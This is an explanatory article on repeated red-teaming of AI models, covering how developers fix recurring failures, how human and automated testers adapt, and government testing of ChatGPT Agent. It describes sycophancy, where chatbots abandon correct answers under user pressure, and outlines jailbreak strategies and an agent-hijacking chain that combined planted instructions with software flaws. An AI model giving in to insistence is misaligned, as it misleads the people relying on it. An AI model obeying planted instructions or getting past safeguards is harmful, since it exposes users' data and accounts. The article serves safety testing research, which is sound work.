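# Repeated red-teaming of AI models: how testers adapt and whether developers change their testing

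## What a red-teaming round is and how developers can respond to a repeated failure

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make the model or its safeguards fail so that its developer can study and fix the failure. The name comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". Some people use the term for any testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls that misleading and treats red-teaming as one phase of a wider testing process.

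Developers usually red-team a system more than once. Testers probe it, the developer fixes what they found, and the testers return, often to find the same weakness again. How the developer should respond depends a good deal on the sense in which the weakness is the same.

### The basic terms

A harmless running example is a user who tells a chatbot that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous stomach cramps. The chatbot correctly disagrees, but accepts the claim after the user repeats it enough times. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) records such a conversation, in which the model kept disagreeing through three rounds of pushback and accepted the claim on the fifth turn.

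A conversation like this is one bad output, and it becomes a failure mode when the pattern recurs across questions. This pattern does, and researchers call it sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which just asking "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46% of a model's answers across ten models and seven tasks. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that, in all three models it covers, several rounds of a wrong opinion overturned more answers than a single round did, on questions the models demonstrably knew.

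A jailbreak is an input technique that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. The swimming conversation is not a jailbreak, since nobody meant the chatbot to refuse the subject, but developers handle both kinds of failure in much the same way. A universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. It worries developers more than a one-off trick does, because an attacker can reuse it with little effort.

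Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or a program) marks as producing the prohibited result. The rate means little unless the test conditions are also known. Suppose a technique works on one try in ten. If a tester allows ten independent tries per request and counts the request as broken when any of them works, the rate becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, for the same technique and model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore tie every rate to three things: what counts as success, which requests the attacker is assumed to care about, and the constraints and resources of the attack.

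*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes safeguards as technical interventions that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which is the product a developer builds with it. Refusal training changes the model itself. The other safeguards belong to the system: classifiers screen inputs and outputs, monitoring checks usage for signs of misuse, and account enforcement bans the people responsible. A jailbreak that beats the refusal training may still fail against a classifier, or may succeed only after so many flagged attempts that the attacker loses the account.

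### One round, step by step

A red-teaming round consists of probing a model, reporting any failure, repairing it and retesting. The developer has to reproduce a reported failure before repairing it.

Both internal teams and outside testers red-team AI models. A developer's internal team can start earliest and sees the most. Outside testers include contractors who sell red-teaming as a service, academic groups, individual researchers (some of them working for bounties) and government institutes. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's practice in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* and stress that the version testers receive affects what they can find. An early snapshot without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but findings from it may be obsolete by launch. The released product includes everything a user would encounter, but by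 then people are already using it. Testers can also automate part of the work with a program that generates attacks.

The tester then writes a report. By that account, OpenAI asks its red-teamers for the prompts and responses, the category of the problem, a risk level and the reasoning behind that level. For the swimming example, the tester would include the whole conversation, since the final message alone would not show what went wrong. The tester would label the problem "sycophancy" and presumably rate the risk as low.

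Reproducing the failure is the developer's job. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, divides debugging into reproduction, diagnosis and fixing. With a language model, reproduction is rarely a yes-or-no matter, because the same conversation can end differently on different runs. The developer might replay the swimming conversation twenty times and see the model give in on seven. The developer then diagnoses which layer failed and why.

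The developer has to make the repair, since outsiders cannot change the model or its classifiers. Whoever found the problem can do the retesting, as ISTQB recommends. ISTQB also says that when time or money is short, the retest may be limited to repeating the steps that produced the original failure and checking that it no longer occurs.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the company's account of real rounds. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between tests. The two teams met roughly every week. OpenAI gave the testers access that ordinary attackers don't have, letting them read its monitoring models' written reasoning and turning off account bans. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed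 reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, separately found an attack that took over ChatGPT Agent sessions about half the time, and OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

### Three senses of "the same failure"

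Suppose the developer fixes the chatbot's failure in the swimming conversation, and a month later a tester reports that the failure is back. The tester could mean that the original conversation, repeated word for word, again ends with the chatbot agreeing about the cramps. In that case, either the fix never worked or later training undid it.

Or the tester could mean that the same technique still works. The swimming conversation now ends correctly, but when a user insists four times that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the chatbot eventually agrees. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction for jailbreaks between an attack instance (one alteration of one prompt) and a jailbreaking method (a process for producing many such alterations).

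The broadest claim is that the same underlying weakness remains. A user who only asks whether the chatbot is sure, without stating a false fact, is using a different technique but may still get it to abandon a correct answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises research that traced sycophancy partly to the human ratings used in training, because raters tend to reward agreement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a study of models' internal workings in which a late stage of processing overrode a correct answer that the model had already represented. If these explanations are right, teaching the chatbot more facts about swimming or Australia would not fix the weakness.

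The claim that two failures share an underlying weakness is a hypothesis, though. Anyone can check whether two prompts are the same, and most people would agree on whether two techniques are, but failures that look alike may have separate causes, and finding out takes diagnostic work that a busy team may skip. A developer can also be right that a problem is fixed while a tester is right that it persists, because the developer means the prompt and the tester means the weakness.

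### Five possible responses

A developer can decide to do nothing. This is sometimes reasonable, because the failure may be trivial, it may not reproduce, or the only available fix may do more damage than the failure. A chatbot that gives in to pressure from a user about stomach cramps is probably a much less serious problem than one that gives in about drug doses.

An instance fix blocks the reported attack and little else. For example, the developer might train the model on the swimming conversation with the correct ending. This is fast, and the model will pass a retest that replays the original conversation.

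A class fix is meant to correct the underlying weakness, including variants that nobody has reported yet. Here it would mean training the chatbot on false corrections across many subjects, with different wordings and numbers of repetitions. *Not One Belief* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning (a short course of further training) on simple synthetic examples reduced sycophancy. Too much of this training could produce a chatbot that never changes its answer, even when the user is right. A class fix therefore has to stop the chatbot from giving in to mere insistence while keeping it responsive to good corrections.

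The only way to tell whether a repair is a class fix or an instance fix is to test it on variants that the developer had not seen while making it. The developer's label for the repair is not enough. OpenAI, for instance, says that it made its monitoring more robust "by improving and measuring it" against universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute had found. We would expect a class fix to improve the score on those jailbreaks, but also an instance fix that covered all of them.

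The developer can also turn the earlier failure into a regression test, which it reruns on each new version of the model. The test does not fix the fault, but it lets the developer detect whether the fault has returned. This matters because training a model for one purpose can disrupt its behaviour elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI turning human red-teamers' findings into automated evaluations that can show whether a desired behaviour persists as models change.

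The last response is a process change, which alters what is tested, by whom, with what access, when, or which results block a release. For the swimming failure, the developer might add long, argumentative conversations to the testing of every new model, bring in outside testers, or refuse to release a model that abandons more than a set share of its correct answers under pressure. Process changes overlap slightly with regression testing. Storing one conversation as a test adds to the list of known failures, whereas a process change alters how people look for failures that are not yet on the list. However, a large suite of pushback tests counts as a process change if its results can block a release.

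Developers can combine these five responses. A careful developer might ship an instance fix today, store a regression test, and work on the class fix for the next version.

### Why repairs can leave the testing unchanged

ISTQB distinguishes testing from quality assurance, which people often confuse. It describes testing as corrective and focused on the product, and quality assurance as preventive and focused on the process. Both use the same test results. In testing, a failure is used to get a defect fixed, while in quality assurance it is used to learn how well development and testing are working. A developer can fix defects conscientiously without ever using the failures to improve the process.

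Suppose a developer's standard tests consist of single questions with single answers. In the first round, an outside tester reports the swimming conversation, and the developer repairs it. In the second, someone reports Sydney, and the developer repairs that too. In the third, the report concerns a bare "are you sure?". Each repair succeeds and passes its retest, but the developer still tests the next model only with single questions, which could not have revealed any of these failures. The sequence of probe, report, reproduce, repair and retest doesn't require anyone to ask why the developer's own tests missed the problem. ISTQB assigns that question to a separate meeting, the retrospective, and says somebody must follow up on the improvements it recommends. A team with a launch date can easily postpone both the meeting and the follow-up.

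A failure can recur even when the testing works. If a developer's own testers catch sycophancy in every new model before release, for example, the problem is in the training. If outsiders keep finding it after release, the developer has a much stronger reason to change its tests.

### Origins in software testing

Regression testing is long established in software, where fixing one fault often creates another or brings back one that engineers thought they had removed. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) uses the term a little more narrowly than AI developers do. It calls checking that the original fault is gone "confirmation testing" and reserves "regression testing" for checking that a change has done no harm elsewhere. In both fields, the number of stored tests grows with each release, so teams automate them.

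Such a collection also has well-known limits, which Boris Beizer described as the "pesticide paradox" in *Software Testing Techniques* (second edition, 1990), in a passage that textarcana (2011) reposted as *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*. He wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method doesn't work against. The usual summary is that a test repeated unchanged stops finding new faults. Beizer's explanation was that programmers who hear about their bugs change their habits, so better feedback makes the tests lose effectiveness faster. Something similar should happen with a model whose developer trains it on the failures its testers report. ISTQB, which repeats the principle, allows an exception for automated regression tests, whose purpose is to catch old faults.

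Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, brought repeated rounds of attack and retraining to conversational AI, borrowing the name and idea from a secure programming contest. They trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers could earn five points a round, with two tries for each point. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that got through, then started another round. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, run a similar loop with an attacking model in place of the workers.

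The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. They almost stopped using swear words, which were common in offensive messages from people who weren't trying to fool a classifier, and by the third round they used negation more often. Retraining also led the classifier to raise more false alarms than the first version on the Wikipedia comments that had served as the original training data.

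The researchers then asked workers to continue a conversation, where a remark that is innocent on its own can be cruel as a reply. The workers' average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, even though the classifier had been repaired once more in between. Three rounds of single-message attacks had made the classifier harder to beat with single messages but left it open to attacks that depended on context. To resist those, it needed the preceding conversation as input as well as more training data. A version built to keep that history separate from the latest message scored 66.4 out of 100 on the new attacks, compared with 59.0 when the researchers withheld the history.

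## How human testers change their methods between rounds

The crowdworkers who attacked Dinan and colleagues' classifier could change their wording but not the format, which the researchers set. People who red-team current models usually have more freedom. When a repair blocks their attack, they have to decide whether to keep working on that weakness and, if so, how to get around the repair.

### What a tester can do after a block

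If a developer has repaired a jailbreak that worked last month and the old prompt now gets a refusal, the tester's easiest next step is to reword it. This takes minutes, and if a paraphrase works, the tester learns that the developer fixed only specific instances of the jailbreak. A single refusal is weak evidence of a repair, because a technique may fail several times in a row even if the developer has repaired nothing.

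Testers can also keep rewording the same prompt indefinitely. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use datasets of red-teaming prompts. Four warned that a dataset can seem broad even when many of its prompts differ by only a few words.

Changing the technique takes more thought than rewording a prompt, since the tester must find a new way to get the same prohibited result. It makes sense after several rewordings have failed. The developer also learns more from a success, which suggests that the repair blocked one technique without fixing the underlying weakness. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, distinguish techniques from strategies, which are broader approaches such as persuasion or fiction, and report that techniques often go out of date sooner. A tester who thinks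 in strategies can therefore look for another technique within the same strategy when one stops working.

Testers can also attack a different part of the system, which the repair may not have touched. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text but often complied when the request came through an image. However, a weakness in one layer may not matter in the finished product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests of the model without all the production safeguards, and the company notes that these tests measure only one layer of its defences.

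Weaknesses that look minor separately can also be worth combining. Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's AI red team, describe an operation in which testers discovered some of a product's internal functions, got the model to write a script that ran them, and used the script to extract private user data. Real attackers don't restrict themselves to one component, so a chain like this reveals a lot about how safe the product is. Building one takes much longer than paraphrasing a prompt and may require specialists from several fields.

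Testers can also move on from a weakness once the developer accepts that it exists, since more examples of it add little. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing targets by starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. By that standard, a model needs different tests when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Inie and colleagues interviewed a tester who used a grid, with attack approaches along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, to see where failures clustered. If testers move on early, a repair that fixed only the reported examples may go unnoticed.

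A new model can change which attacks are likely to work even if its safeguards stay the same. Larger models can often decode text that smaller ones can't, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, and their greater skill at following instructions may make them easier to jailbreak. If an attack failed because the old model couldn't interpret it, the tester has good reason to try it again on the new one.

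### How CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in July 2025 with a team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agent security. Early access helped the team understand the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version.

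According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new software flaws of a traditional kind. Under certain circumstances, they could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first concluded that an attacker couldn't exploit the flaws, because security measures elsewhere in the product seemed to prevent it.

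The CAISI team kept analysing the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and found a way to exploit them by adding an agent hijacking attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. CAISI had also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

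The attack succeeded 50% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, so the hijacking step probably explains most of the failures. That rate would still be very useful to an attacker who could target many users. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or which part of the attack chain it fixed. Removing the two software flaws would have stopped this attack, but anyone who could still hijack the agent could look for another flaw to combine with it.

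If CAISI had rated each flaw separately, it would have reported two apparently harmless bugs. Testers therefore have good reason to keep a list of the flaws they couldn't exploit and revisit it whenever they learn a new technique. The mix of skills probably mattered too, because a jailbreak specialist might never have looked for the software flaws and a conventional security tester might have given up on them.

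### How privileged access changes the work

An ordinary attacker sees only an answer or a refusal, and often can't tell which layer of the system produced the refusal. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed got round a similar problem by writing a model's background instructions themselves, so they could check whether an attack had overridden them. Government testers get far more help. The AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

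Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers a range of models, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. Without an unprotected version for comparison, a tester who gets a vague answer to a dangerous question can't tell whether a safeguard blocked a fuller answer or the model couldn't have given one.

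Anthropic also let the testers look for weaknesses in prototypes of its safeguards before anyone relied on them. It gave the testers live classifier scores, which can save a great deal of time. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5. If a tester rewords a blocked request and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the tester knows that the change helped, even though the request is still blocked. Without the score, the tester would learn almost nothing from the second attempt.

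The AI Security Institute could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, which may show why a monitor flagged one conversation and missed another. OpenAI says it also switched off individual safeguards, which let the testers probe one component at a time, and built special configurations in response to their results.

All this makes the testing faster but less like a real attack. OpenAI notes that malicious users without the same access and expertise would find some of these failures much harder to discover. Switching off account bans may make the biggest difference, because it lets a tester trigger the monitors repeatedly while perfecting an attack, when a real attacker would probably lose the account first. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that, towards the end of their rapid testing in 2025, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques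 and raised many flags during development.

Privileged access seems clearly worth having when the aim is to find weaknesses. A developer could reasonably argue that some of the attacks found this way would never happen in practice, but a determined attacker can open new accounts or practise on another company's model, and others can copy an attack once one person succeeds. Results obtained with privileged access are a poor guide to how often real attackers would succeed, unless the testers also record how many flags each attack raises or repeat the attack under ordinary conditions.

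### What testers say about their methods

Much of the research on testers' habits relies on interviews, so it shows what testers say they do, not which methods work best. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, asked each one to suggest others, and invited interviewees to demonstrate an attack. Only some of the interviewees belonged to professional red teams.

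These testers relied heavily on intuition and on each other's discoveries. Even one professional team began its work on language models by doing what Twitter users were doing. Apart from the professionals, most testers spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or outputs, though many thought they should. This makes repeated rounds harder, since a tester who has lost the original conversation can't show that the same failure has returned. Inie and colleagues note that many of the attacks had already stopped working on the most popular models by the time the study appeared.

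By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products, and it advises testers to try simple techniques first. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal calculations to optimise an input, which takes a lot of computation and typically requires full access to the model. When Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models, it attacked and repaired them over several rounds to cover a wide variety of harms. These are Microsoft's own conclusions, though, and its five case studies don't include success rates that would let others compare the techniques.

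Testers may know that their method misses something and use it anyway. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked on single-message attacks, although participants stressed that good red-teaming should also cover longer conversations. One possible reason is that single messages are easier to produce and score in bulk. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so developers' own teams may well differ. Academic testers also have their own reasons for choosing a method. One interviewee with a background in machine learning disliked work that consisted of rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little technically. A researcher who feels that way may not want to check whether last year's attack still works.

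### Returning testers and newcomers

Developers that keep the same outside testers say that working with them repeatedly makes the testing more useful. OpenAI says that ongoing collaborations can go deeper and be more valuable than one-off tests before a launch. Anthropic likewise says that sustained work lets outside teams develop expertise in its systems and find more complex vulnerabilities. In one of its examples, government testers used an automated system to help refine a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Returning testers can also remember which fixes looked fragile in earlier rounds. But both companies are defending arrangements they chose, and neither compares its returning testers with new ones. The companies also have a practical reason to prefer people they already trust with unreleased models.

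Testers who work closely with a model's developers may search less widely for failures, however. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming or was close to it, and concluded that such testers tend to follow predictable paths. One interviewee described them as "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The interviewee was a university researcher, not a member of a company's internal team, and interviews can't establish whether these testers find fewer or less varied failures.

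Another interviewee, an outside expert on a government project, described the opposite pressure. His manager told the testers to use their imagination and skip any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. This instruction would stop testers from repeating themselves, but repaired weaknesses can return, so someone has to try the old attacks as well.

New testers help most when they know something the first team doesn't. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites earlier research in which most employees who did red-teaming had limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical fields. Another round with the same people would not fill that gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe calling in specialists when neither the team nor an automated judge could assess the risk of an answer. They name medicine as one field where automated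 judges are less reliable.

An expert can't replace the people who will use the product. A developer of a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had advised on it and that its questionnaires were sound in themselves. Users still often felt confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them the questionnaires.

A developer can have a returning team repeat old attacks and build complicated attack chains while a new team explores. Anthropic tells trusted government testers about the vulnerabilities it has documented, which saves them from rediscovering known flaws but may also draw them towards the same areas. A new team could work without that information for the first few days and then read it.

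### How instructions and rewards steer testers

Testers' choices also depend on what they are asked and paid to find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some instructions told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into categories. Testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Incentives included fixed payments, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety.

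The researchers then tested how much the instructions matter. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A second language model produced 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm very generally or very specifically than when the description was in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. People might react to the instructions differently from a language model. Feffer and colleagues also did not test the effect of pay.

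Pay probably matters a good deal to how testers work. A bounty that rewards only universal jailbreaks gives testers a reason to ignore a failure that affects one kind of request, even if it is very harmful. A bounty for every accepted report could instead encourage testers to submit many easy variants. In HackAPrompt, a public competition, entrants almost always had to make a model produce one fixed phrase, and Inie and colleagues wonder whether that goal influenced the strategies people used. Anthropic says that public bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while specialist teams can find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge. If so, a developer that relied on bounties alone would miss some of those subtler problems.

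Clients and employers can also discourage testers from finding too much. Two of the people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed worked for firms that sell red-teaming. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other's team broke into the underlying systems of a weather prediction product and found that the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The team's leaders eventually ordered it to stop attacking. These are two people's recollections, but late testing may help explain the pressure. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding costs the most to act on.

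Some testers have little room to adapt. The expert whose manager asked for imagination also received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. The expert wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. If the next round uses the same list, testers may get better at getting the chatbot to use those terms, but they will have no reason to look for harmful answers that don't contain them.

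## How automated testing learns from earlier attempts

Developers can automate much of this work with a program that can reword a prompt thousands of times and change its approach after every answer. However, the program learns only from what its designers reward. If they reward only successful attacks, it may mostly repeat one that works.

### The loop

An automated red-teaming system usually has three parts. A generator, normally a language model, proposes a test. The model under attack, called the target, answers it. A judge, which may be another language model or an ordinary program, scores the answer, and the score influences what the generator proposes next.

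In the swimming example, the generator might write a single message claiming that swimming after a meal causes cramps. The target disagrees, and the judge records a failed attack. The generator then tries a longer conversation, the target agrees with the claim on the fifth turn, and the judge records a success. Based on that result, the generator may try long conversations about other false beliefs. Without this last step, the system would only work through a fixed list of prompts.

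### Three ways to use a result

The simplest way to use a result is to show it to the generator. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-Red*, a paper on OpenAI's automated red-teaming model of that name, using an ordinary language model with no further training as the generator. The generator had to make a target break an instruction that should have taken priority, such as one from an app's developer. It made the same number of attempts either independently or in sequence, where it could see how the target had responded to each earlier attempt. The sequential attempts solved more of the problems, especially when the generator had many attempts. This method works immediately, but the generator loses what it has learned when the session ends, and a long history may not fit in its context.

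Designers can instead give the system a library of known strategies and let it learn which ones to choose. This is a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must decide whether to keep playing the slot machine that has paid best so far or try the others. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet. Combining one request with two tactics gives over 8 trillion possibilities. For each attempt, their system drew 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network chose the most promising one for the generator to turn into an attack.

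The experiment involved 10,000 attempts against each of three open models. Random combinations of requests and tactics succeeded 25%, 9% and 18% of the time. A version of the system that strongly favoured what had already worked succeeded 57%, 45% and 56% of the time, and a more exploratory version succeeded 36%, 16% and 25% of the time. The system never reuses a successful combination, so it has to learn what successful combinations have in common. This takes little compute because only the small network needs training. The system is limited by its library, which contains only requests and tactics that somebody has already documented.

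Training the generator itself by reinforcement learning takes the most computing power. The generator writes many attacks, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the generator to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The generator retains what it learns after the session and can apply it to new requests. It may also find strategies that no library contains. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, an early version discovered a new kind of attack in which planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. But it is much harder to see what a trained generator has learned than to read a bandit's list of highest-rated strategies.

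### Why the loop returns to one weakness

Suppose a generator has found that presenting a request as fiction works 80% of the time, while a new idea works 20% of the time. Fiction earns four times as much reward per attempt. Its fiftieth success also earns as much reward as its first, although the developer learns almost nothing new from it. Reinforcement learning therefore leads the generator to use fiction more often, which leaves fewer chances to discover that the new idea would work well with some refinement.

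Even systems designed for variety can produce similar attacks. Yun and colleagues show three attacks from a system trained with GFlowNets, a method meant to sample many different successful attacks rather than only the best one. All three ask how to find someone's home or current location.

Automated red-teamers often either repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work, according to OpenAI's presentation of *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method was meant to make attacks both varied and effective, partly by having a separate step produce a wide range of goals for the generator.

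### Paying for novelty

An obvious remedy is to add a novelty bonus to the reward:

score = success + w × novelty

Here success is the chance that the attack works, novelty is how much the attack differs from earlier ones, and w is the weight given to novelty. The numbers below are invented.

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Score at w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
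| Familiar and strong | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| New and weaker | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| New and nearly useless | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.02 |

The new, weaker attack scores higher than the familiar one when w exceeds 0.375, which is the gap in success divided by the gap in novelty (0.30 / 0.80). Above about 0.87, even the nearly useless attack beats the familiar one, so the generator can get a good score by writing strange prompts that almost never work. One way to avoid this is to add the novelty bonus only when an attack succeeds. At w = 1, the expected scores would then be 0.88 for the familiar attack, 0.95 for the new one and 0.04 for the nearly useless one.

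The novelty bonus also has to shrink as an attack becomes familiar. Once the generator has used the new attack often enough for its novelty to fall to 0.2, it scores only 0.60 at w = 0.5 under the original formula. The old attack then has the highest score again, unless the generator has found something else.

Novelty is harder to measure than to add to a formula. The usual method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measures the angle between the lists. Yun and colleagues found that attacks could look varied by this measure while most of them concerned the same few kinds of harm. So they also sorted the attacks into categories of harm and counted two attacks as different only if their categories differed. But this measure misses even large differences in technique, since it treats two attacks as identical if both ask for the same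 kind of harmful content.

A novelty bonus made little difference in one set of experiments. Researchers retrained target models on the attacks that each method had found, then tested them against attacks from all the methods. Models retrained on attacks from a generator with a novelty bonus resisted 82.9% of attacks on average, compared with 81.5% for a simpler method without one. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

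### How much variety a generator can lose

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the effect of rewarding an attack generator only for successful attacks. The generator was an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was a smaller one. In each round, the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 prohibited requests, learned from the results, and repeated both steps once. The target then trained on some of the successful attacks. Tava ran the experiment three times, for 12 rounds each.

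To measure variety, Tava had the generator write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests and calculated the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request. Attacks on different requests would differ anyway, so comparing them would not isolate the generator's variety. By round 12, the average distance had fallen by 37%, 39% and 37% in the three runs, a decline that the attack success rate alone would not have revealed. Over the same rounds, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original, unrepaired target rose from between 0% and 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

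Diversity fell unevenly. In two of the runs, the spread first rose well above its starting level, and none of the runs met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity at rounds 4 or 8. The mix of strategies also changed, with hypothetical or fictional framing rising from 14% of successful attacks in the first three training updates to 63% in the last three. At the last update, this framing made up 79% of successes in one run but only 32% in another.

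Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, after seeing a checkpoint at which all three runs had clearly lost more than 25% of their starting diversity, the threshold for a meaningful loss. Stopping there makes the result look more certain than it is, because diversity fluctuated. In one run, it had earlier recovered from 66% to 83% of its starting level within two updates. The attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was between 28% and 32%, with enough uncertainty that it could have been below 25%.

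The larger problem is that Tava trained only one kind of system. The experiment included no version with a novelty bonus and none with a fixed target, so it can't show whether the success-only reward caused the narrowing. It also covers only single-message attacks on one small model. But three runs narrowed as they became more successful, which is a good reason for developers to track variety separately from success.

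### Changing the target: Active Attacks

A developer can also remove the reward for old attacks by repairing the target during the search, as Yun and colleagues do in their method, Active Attacks. The generator attacks for a while, then the researchers train the target to refuse all the successful prompts collected so far. They also reset the generator to its original state so that it doesn't keep repeating the kinds of attack that worked on the old target. After several rounds, they train a final generator on the prompts from every round. Each temporary generator can therefore specialise in a few weaknesses while the combined prompts still cover many.

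The researchers tested the method on four open models with up to about 7 billion parameters, giving each reinforcement learning method the same number of attempts. To compare Active Attacks with the earlier GFlowNet system, they trained one target model on each system's attacks, then tested it against the other system's attacks. GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target trained on GFlowNet's. The researchers present this as a relative gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different attacks on different targets. They show that the Active Attacks collection covered nearly everything GFlowNet had found and much more.

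The periodic repairs added 1 hour 18 minutes to a training run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%. Variety by category increased for about five rounds and then levelled off.

Tava also trained its target after every round, but the attacks still became less varied. One likely reason is that this training was too weak. The median share of training attacks that beat the current target rose from about 4% in the early updates to 40% in the last three, so the generator could keep exploiting much the same weaknesses. Tava also never reset the generator. Retraining the target probably encourages exploration only if it fixes the weaknesses being exploited, and resetting the generator may matter too.

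Active Attacks requires permission to retrain the target model, which most outside testers don't have. They could run it on an open model and try the resulting attacks on other models. A developer would need to rerun any attacks found after retraining against the original model, because some might exploit faults that the retraining introduced.

### Following weaknesses without training: CART

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that adapts its choice of tests without changing any of the models. It first tries each of 12 risk categories, including jailbreaks, hallucination and excessive refusal. It then runs more tests in the categories that have produced failures.

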